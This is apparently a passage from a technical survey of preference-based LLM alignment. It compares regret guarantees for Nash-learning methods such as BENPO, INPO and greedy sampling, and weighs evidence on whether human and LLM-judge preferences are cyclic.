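In each round, BENPO fits a preference function by maximum likelihood, computes its exact Nash policy, and draws one response y from that policy. It then searches all possible responses for the y′ whose comparison with y is most uncertain. A comparison's uncertainty is the most that two functions in the class can disagree about it, relative to their disagreement on past comparisons. BENPO then collects one label comparing y with y′. Ye and colleagues choose a whole policy for exploration, whereas BENPO's choice of a separate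 response for each y allows a sharper analysis.

The duality gaps of its policies add up to at most the order of

d log(T|𝒫|/δ)/β,

where d is the eluder coefficient of the preference class, which can itself grow slowly with T. With one label per round, halving the average gap takes roughly twice as many labels.

The improvement from √T to log T comes from the same curvature that gave the 1/n rate for logged data. If the fitted function is wrong by at most e on every pair, the duality gap is at most 2e, as it is without a penalty. The curvature gives a second bound, 4e²/β, which is smaller only when e is below β/2. With β = 0.01, the faster rate helps only when the errors are under half a percentage point.

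For a problem with three responses, a preference class of a million functions and β = 0.01, the theorem's constants imply that about 60 million labels bring BENPO's average gap down to 0.1. In the example above, INPO can still have a gap of about 0.5 after 1.8 billion labels. BENPO has this advantage because it is given a class that contains P* and can request any comparison. With 10^500 possible responses, nobody could carry out its search or compute its Nash policies.

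### When greedy sampling explores enough

The greedy method of Wu and colleagues skips the search and compares the fitted Nash policy's responses with the reference policy's. A strong KL penalty makes this comparison sufficient, but the method introduces a factor exponential in 1/β.

Their bound also depends on the eluder dimension, which is BENPO's coefficient d under another name: the most uncertainty that a sequence of comparisons can keep revealing. It can be very large for rich classes such as neural networks. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove it. For the same algorithm under general preferences, they bound the regret by the order of

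(1/β) e^(3/β) log T · log(|𝒫|T/δ).

The argument relies on the penalty, which keeps all possible Nash policies close to the reference policy. The probabilities that any two of these policies assign to a response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β), so data from every earlier round cover the current policy up to that factor. After t − 1 rounds, the average squared error under the current policy is therefore at most of the order of e^(2/β) log(|𝒫|T/δ)/(t − 1). Summing 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives log T. Converting prediction error into regret adds the remaining factor of e^(1/β)/β.

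Wang and colleagues also improve the bound that still depends on the eluder dimension. The earlier proof, written out in full, has a factor of e^(3/β)/β + e^(9/β)/β³, which they reduce to e^(1/β)/β. At β = 0.1, the factor falls from about 10^42 to about 220,000. Under Bradley-Terry, with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound without the eluder dimension has e^(2/β) instead of e^(3/β).

They compare greedy sampling with a method that adds an exploration bonus for uncertain comparisons. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bonus method's regret is at most the smaller of d/β and √(dT), where d is the eluder dimension. The greedy bound is better when e^(3/β) log T is below d. For T = 10,000, d must exceed about 185 when β = 1 and about 10^14 when β = 0.1.

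A simulation with three prompts, three responses and observed rewards showed the same pattern. Greedy sampling had lower regret than sampling with the bonus when the penalty was strong or moderate, but higher regret when the penalty was weak. The simulation used rewards rather than comparisons, so it illustrates the trade-off but does not test the theorem for general preferences.

Some exponential factor is probably unavoidable for greedy sampling. Suppose the preference class in the three-response example also contains a function under which B beats both A and C. Comparing B with itself cannot rule out this function. A greedy learner that fits it will keep answering B until the reference policy produces A or C, which takes billions of draws when β = 0.01.

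With a different measure of success, the regret bound need not grow with T. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, judges a Bradley-Terry learner only by the response that its fitted reward ranks first. If the reward class contains the true reward and, under every reward in the class, the best response leads the others by a fixed margin, the expected total regret stays bounded however long training runs. Rare responses still matter because the bound has to account for the time the data take to reveal the best response. The result also requires a reward, so it doesn't apply to cyclic preferences.

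### Exploration by assumption

Lee and colleagues avoid the exponential factor without searching for an exploration policy. In their bilinear model, preferences depend on d known features of each response. They assume the learner already has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. C_min measures the variation in the direction where the responses vary least, and is at most 1/d.

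Their greedy algorithm compares a response from the fitted Nash policy with one from the exploration policy. Leaving out constants that depend on the link function, its regret is at most about

the smaller of d⁴(log T)²/(β C_min) and d²√T · log T/√C_min.

The first bound uses the squared error and the second uses the error itself, so the second is tighter when β is very small. The proof relies on the strong convexity of the penalty, not on the formula for KL-optimal policies, so it also covers other penalties, including the χ² divergence.

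In the three-response example, a uniform exploration policy would sample A a third of the time, which would remove the difficulty. The assumption supplies the exploration that INPO lacks. Lee and colleagues say they want to separate the effect of the penalty from the problem of exploration, and they suggest that sampling from several language models, or at several temperatures, provides similar variety in practice. That is plausible for common kinds of response, but it does not guarantee variation in every direction.

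The logarithmic bound also grows quickly with the dimension d. Since 1/C_min is at least d, the bound contains a factor of at least d⁵, which is about 10^18 for 4,096 features. A second algorithm explores for a fixed number of rounds, fits a low-rank matrix and then commits to that matrix's Nash policy. For a matrix of rank 2r, its regret is of order √(rT/β)/C_min², or r^(1/3) T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3) with a different exploration period. These bounds have no explicit powers of d, but they still grow with d through 1/C_min.

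### The guarantees compared

The table covers general preferences and leaves out logarithms of the class sizes. "All policies" means every policy that can produce the same responses as the reference policy.

| Method | Preference class | Policy class | Computation assumed | Growth of regret in T | Dependence on β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | None | Mirror-descent realizability | Exact regression | Linear in the example until A or C appears | Needs about e^(1/(4β)) samples in the example |
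| ENPO | None | Mirror-descent realizability, bounded log-ratios | Exact regression, joint search for explorer and rival | √T, with about t³ labels in round t | 1/β² |
| Ye and colleagues, online | Contains P* | All policies | Nash oracle, search for the most uncertain opponent | √T | Not exponential |
| BENPO | Contains P* | All policies | Nash oracle, search over all responses | log T | 1/β |
| Greedy sampling, Wang and colleagues | Contains P* | All policies | Nash oracle | (log T)² | e^(3/β)/β |
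| Greedy sampling, Lee and colleagues | Bilinear in known features | All policies, plus a given exploration policy | Nash oracle | (log T)² or √T | 1/β or none |
| Explore, then commit, Lee and colleagues | Bilinear with low rank | All policies, plus a given exploration policy | Nash oracle | √T or T^(2/3) | 1/√β or none |

INPO and ENPO rely on essentially the same realizability assumption, so the search for an explorer, along with many more labels, removes the exponential. Assuming a preference class that contains P* makes logarithmic regret possible, because the learner can then reuse every label when its policy changes. Whether the learner also avoids the exponential depends on how it gets informative responses. BENPO searches for them, the bilinear methods assume a policy that supplies them, and greedy sampling without either gets them only when it happens to draw them. Every method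 here with logarithmic regret uses a Nash oracle, and Nan and colleagues leave open whether a method can achieve such regret with ordinary optimization alone.

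## Whether real preferences and trained models call for more than a reward

Methods for general preferences need wider data coverage, more deliberate exploration and harder computation than methods that fit a reward. Whether these demands are justified depends on how often real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, and on whether such violations explain why models trained without a reward do better.

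### Cycles in individual people

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic evidence that people can have cyclic preferences. Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a list in which each gamble had a slightly smaller prize than the one before and a slightly higher chance of winning. Between adjacent gambles, people tended to overlook the small difference in odds and take the larger prize. But the difference between the first and last gambles was too big to overlook, so they chose the last, which made their preferences cyclic. The experiment shows that cycles can happen but doesn't measure how common they are, because Tversky picked the eight participants from a group of 18 after a first session suggested they would behave this way.

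Cyclic preferences are also hard to distinguish from mistakes. Suppose someone ranks A over B over C but independently gives the wrong answer on each pair with probability e. The three answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 9 percent for e = 0.1. Pure guessing gives 25 percent. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, 98 economics students compared options that differed in the risk of immediate death, extra years of life and days of migraine per week. The experimenters chose the values so that anyone who favours whichever option is better on most attributes will choose in a cycle. But each student saw each pair only once, so any one student's cycle could just as well be a mistake.

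Repeating every choice many times makes it possible to test the frequencies. One test, weak stochastic transitivity, checks whether a person's majority choices form a cycle. Another checks whether the frequencies could come from a random mix of consistent rankings. A consistent ranking can include at most two of A over B, B over C and C over A, so under such a mix the three frequencies add up to at most 2. The cycle with three probabilities of two thirds adds up to exactly 2 and passes this second test. The 80 percent cycle from the first section adds up to 2.4, so no population of consistent people could produce it. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, used both tests to reclassify the participants of an earlier study, because they thought its index of intransitivity had no basis in a model of how people choose.

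Researchers still disagree about how much intransitivity remains after accounting for noise. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a 2025 review, calls violations of transitivity relatively scarce. But *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that the cycles they saw were real preferences. They used a paradox that works like nontransitive dice. If gamble A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, then A pays more than B five times in nine, and so does B against C and C against A. Someone who always takes the gamble that is likelier to pay more has cyclic preferences without making any mistake. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2022), whom Pásztor and colleagues cite, use response times as well as choices to separate preference from noise, and they also attribute a sizeable share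 of violations to real cycles.

So some individual cycles are probably real, but the clearest ones come from options designed to produce them. Two answers to a chatbot prompt differ in several ways at once, such as accuracy, length and tone, which is the same condition the health experiment relies on. This makes cycles plausible for chatbot answers but doesn't show how often they occur.

### Cycles in populations

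A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent, so the case for general preferences doesn't depend on individuals being inconsistent. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask how likely such cycles are. They require only that a reward rank each pair of responses as the majority does, which is a weaker condition than Bradley-Terry. They prove that, when there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no majority cycle, and that any cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves.

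When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6 percent of the draws gave a cycle. The chance of a cycle grows with the number of responses. If three labellers each pick a ranking uniformly at random, their majority preferences form a cycle on a given triple of responses one time in 18. We can split 300 responses into 100 triples with no response in common. These triples are independent, so the chance of at least one cycle is above 99 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any panel of at least three labellers, this chance approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight λ and a labeller builds a ranking from the top, picking each next response with probability proportional to its weight.

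From this they conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences. The Luce model is an odd basis for that conclusion, because a reward describes its population perfectly. A randomly drawn labeller prefers y to y′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′), which is Bradley-Terry with reward log λ. The cycles arise because the panel is small. If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, then across the population the first beats the second 67 percent of the time, the second beats the third 67 percent of the time, and the first beats the third 80 percent of the time, exactly as Bradley-Terry requires. Yet a panel of three labellers produces a majority cycle in 2.5 percent of cases. With hundreds of responses of similar quality, a small panel will almost certainly produce at least one cycle. This is a good reason to distrust majority votes from a few labellers, but it isn't evidence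 that the population has cycles.

A cycle also does little harm unless it is at the top. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51, 51 and 54 percent, while a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent. The Nash policy without a penalty always gives the fourth response. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of labels would also rank it first, because its vote shares add up to 1.56, compared with 1.52 for its nearest rival.

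Measuring cycles among real labellers directly requires many labels on each of the three pairs formed from the same three responses. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so they provide little evidence about cycles.

### Cycles in model judges

In most recent experiments the labeller is another model, which makes the rate of intransitive choices easy to measure. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers to the AlpacaEval instructions in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took three models at a time, showed each pair of answers in both orders, and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's choices violated transitivity on 4.0 percent of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5 percent when they were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was between 20.9 and 22.9 percent in every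 case.

Guessing would produce cycles about 25 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing. On more than 96 percent of instructions, at least one of its choices depended on which answer came first. An error rate of 4 to 9 percent per comparison would be enough to explain GPT-4-Turbo's figures. Position bias was part of the cause for GPT-4-Turbo too, but some cycles remained on instructions where it made the same choice in both orders for all three pairs. Xu and colleagues suspect that its criteria shift from pair to pair when the answers are close in quality.

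Better judges have fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2.0 percent for GPT-4o when it rates pairs on a five-point scale, and finds GPT-4o less intransitive than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These judges are all old by now, and current ones are probably more consistent. However, both papers found that asking the judge to reason step by step made its choices less transitive, and the second found that it also made them more accurate, which doesn't fit the idea that cycles come only from incompetence.

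People who build judges usually treat cycles as a defect. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing them from the data used to train judges. A method that looks for the Nash policy takes a stable cycle in the judge's choices as part of the preference function, whatever caused it. If a bias caused the cycle, the policy will randomize among several answers because of that bias. A developer who wants to follow human preferences would rather have a judge without that cycle.

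Cycles disappear at the level of whole models. None of the 1,140 possible triples among the 20 models that Xu and colleagues compared formed a cycle. The probabilities deviated slightly from Bradley-Terry, which predicts that two tied models will beat a third equally often. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 percent of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68 percent of the time. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the full round robin still brought the ranking closer to human votes than AlpacaEval's single baseline did, with a Kendall rank correlation of 86.3 percent instead of 82.1 percent. So one score per model works well. But averaging over hundreds of instructions can hide cycles on individual ones, and a policy has to answer prompts one at a time.

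### Why pairwise models are more accurate

If preferences needed more than a reward, a general preference model should predict them better than a reward model. In 2024, Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same starting networks on the same data and tested them on RewardBench, where each prompt comes with one better and one worse response. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the better response.

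| Starting network | Kind of model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Bradley-Terry | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-2B | Preference | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Bradley-Terry | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Preference | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

On reasoning, the preference models made a quarter fewer errors than the Bradley-Terry reward models with the small network, and less than half as many with the larger one. Elsewhere the differences were small. Ye and colleagues tuned the data mix and training settings mainly for the Bradley-Terry model, so if anything the comparison favours it.

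Intransitivity can't explain this gain. The test has only one pair per prompt, so it contains no cycles, and a scalar reward could in principle score 100 percent. The gain is also largest in mathematics and code, where the better answer is usually the correct one, and a preference for correct answers is transitive. A likelier explanation is that the preference model processes both answers together and can compare them where they diverge, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately. The preference model also outputs its choice as text through the network's existing output layer, while a reward model has to learn a new one.

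Ye and colleagues also point out that Bradley-Terry models match only about 70 percent of human labels, which they take as a sign that human preferences are too complicated for such models. Noise in the labels could equally explain this figure. If a typical labeller sides with the majority three times out of four, no model can match more than 75 percent of new labels.

Prompted judges also take both responses as input, but according to Lambert they tend to score below trained reward models, so comparing responses together is not always enough to do better. A fairer test of whether cycles matter would compare a Bradley-Terry model with preference embeddings, which allow cycles but still process each response separately. The test set would need several labelled pairs per prompt, because otherwise it would contain no cycles for the embeddings to capture.

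### Where the training labels came from

General-preference methods have done well on benchmarks since 2024. That year, Rosset and colleagues used DNO to raise a seven-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 7 to 33 percent, a record for a model of that size. But the training pairs came from GPT-4's rankings, which can't contain cycles, and GPT-4 was closely related to the model that judged the final test.

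Nan and colleagues ran the most careful recent experiments in 2026, comparing the reward-based XPO with INPO and with DENPO, a version of ENPO that needs less compute. DENPO replaces ENPO's search for an explorer with a policy trained to go further in the direction of the latest update. All three methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. Nan and colleagues trained every configuration three times, and the table gives the averages, with standard deviations for the win rates. The two AlpacaEval 2 columns both correct for answer length but use different judges. MT-Bench is a score out of ten, and Arena-Hard is a win rate against an early GPT-4.

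| Method | Step size η | AlpacaEval 2 (gpt-4o-mini) | AlpacaEval 2 (gpt-4-turbo) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 34.8 | 28.6 | 6.64 | 36.4 |
| XPO | – | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 40.8 ± 0.6 | 6.91 | 45.3 ± 2.6 |
| INPO | 133 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 6.99 | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
| INPO | 1,067 | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 5.38 | 17.7 ± 5.4 |
| DENPO | 133 | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 6.93 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
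| DENPO | 1,067 | 58.3 ± 1.0 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 7.04 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

With the largest steps, INPO was worse than the starting model on all four measures in every run, while DENPO had its best results. With INPO's default step size, DENPO had no advantage. The best DENPO setting beat the best INPO setting by 4.6 points under gpt-4o-mini, much more than the noise. Its lead is less certain under gpt-4-turbo and on Arena-Hard, and negligible on MT-Bench.

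Extra compute doesn't explain DENPO's lead over INPO. DENPO takes about twice as many GPU-hours per round, so Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to six rounds, which used about as many GPU-hours as three rounds of DENPO. INPO's win rate under gpt-4o-mini was then 45.6 percent, against 57.9 percent for DENPO. The best earlier checkpoint of INPO had reached 54.0 percent.

However, all the training feedback came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that gives each response a single score. Labels based on such scores can't contain a cycle, so the reward-based view was correct by construction, yet the two methods built for general preferences still beat XPO. Their advantage must therefore come from something other than handling cycles, perhaps the way they update the policy or their use of win rates, which limit how much a single very high score can count. Tuning may also have contributed,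 since Nan and colleagues tried four step sizes for INPO and DENPO but report only one setting for XPO. DENPO's lead over INPO can't be credited to exploration alone, because DENPO also has a term that keeps successive policies close together, and it trains on plain pairs of samples instead of the best and worst of eight.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which adapts INPO to text-to-image diffusion models, has the same limitation. On one set of test prompts, images from its version of the SDXL model beat the original model's in 77.0 percent of comparisons, averaged over five automatic measures, compared with 72.0 percent for an online form of DPO. To make the training labels, Hu, Bai and colleagues generated eight images per prompt, ranked them with the same five scoring models used in the final evaluation, and took the images with the best and worst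 average rank.

Five judges can easily produce a cycle. Suppose two rank the images ABC, two rank them BCA, and one ranks them CAB. A then beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. Averaging the ranks removes the cycle and puts B first, although most judges prefer A to B. Hu and colleagues thus had a source of general preferences and turned it into a scalar before training.

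### The nearest thing to a controlled comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with iterative DPO and with INPO, using labels from either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a pairwise preference model. Before this training, the model scored 16.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.2 percent on Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, reward labels | AlpacaEval 2, preference labels | Arena-Hard, reward labels | Arena-Hard, preference labels |
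|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 28.5 | 24.2 | 29.6 |
| INPO | 37.6 | 42.6 | 34.7 | 37.8 |

Changing the method from DPO to INPO raises scores by 8 to 14 points, whichever labeller is used, while changing the labeller raises them by 0.2 to 5.4 points. If INPO did better because it can handle cycles, its lead over DPO should be larger with the preference model's labels, since only those could be cyclic. The lead is larger with those labels on AlpacaEval 2 (14.1 points compared with 9.3) but smaller on Arena-Hard (8.2 compared with 10.5). Zhang and colleagues take the better results with preference labels as evidence for general preferences. But pairwise models are also more accurate, as the RewardBench comparison showed, and more accurate labels should help any method.

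Cyclic preferences also had little chance to affect training, because each round used new prompts and kept at most one pair per prompt, and one pair can't form a cycle. They could do so only indirectly, for instance if the labeller favoured short answers over long ones on some prompts, long ones over formatted ones on others, and formatted ones over short ones on the rest, and the network generalized across all these prompts.

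Pásztor and colleagues trained against a pairwise preference model fitted to human ratings of five qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity, so its preferences could form cycles. Their Nash-MD policy beat a reward-maximizing baseline in 60.7 percent of comparisons. The same preference model judged those comparisons, so the result mostly shows that Nash-MD optimized that model well. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model with feedback from a pairwise judge. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.8 percent to 35.0 percent for the Leader's first answers and to 44.6 percent for the Follower's revisions. A DPO model from the same starting point reached 33.4 percent, but it was trained on different responses and feedback.

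### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The missing control is a labeller that is as accurate as a pairwise model but has no cycles in its preferences. It isn't difficult to build. For each prompt, the experimenter samples eight responses and has the preference model compare all 28 pairs. One group of training runs uses these comparisons as they are. A second group fits one score per response to the 28 results, then labels the pairs by score. Both groups use a labeller that reads two answers together, but only the first keeps the cycles. Each group should include INPO and a reward-based method such as iterative DPO, with the same samples, the same compute and several pairs per prompt. INPO's lead should shrink in the second group if it comes from handling general preferences, and should be about the same in both if it comes from better optimization.

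The usual benchmarks would not detect the difference. AlpacaEval compares every answer with that of one fixed model. Against a fixed opponent, each response has a single win rate, so the best policy always gives the response with the highest win rate, and the ability to handle cycles doesn't help. The choice of opponent also strongly affects the rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout. A better test is to train a new opponent against each finished policy, with the original preference model as the judge, and measure how often the opponent wins. This estimates the duality gap, the quantity the theory is about.

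Randomizing may help only a little. When a group of people with consistent individual preferences has a three-way cycle, at least one of the three responses still wins at least a third of its comparisons against its strongest rival, so randomizing can improve the worst case by at most 17 percentage points. If 5 percent of prompts had such a cycle among their best responses, the average improvement would be less than one percentage point. In Nan and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between identical runs was often larger than that. The experiment should therefore report results separately for prompts with and without cycles, which the 28 comparisons per prompt already identify.

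For human preferences, the first step would be even simpler. One could take the three best responses to each of a few hundred prompts and collect about a hundred labels on each pair. That many labels per pair is enough to distinguish a two-thirds majority from a tie, and the results would show how often preferences form cycles among the responses that a well-trained policy chooses between.
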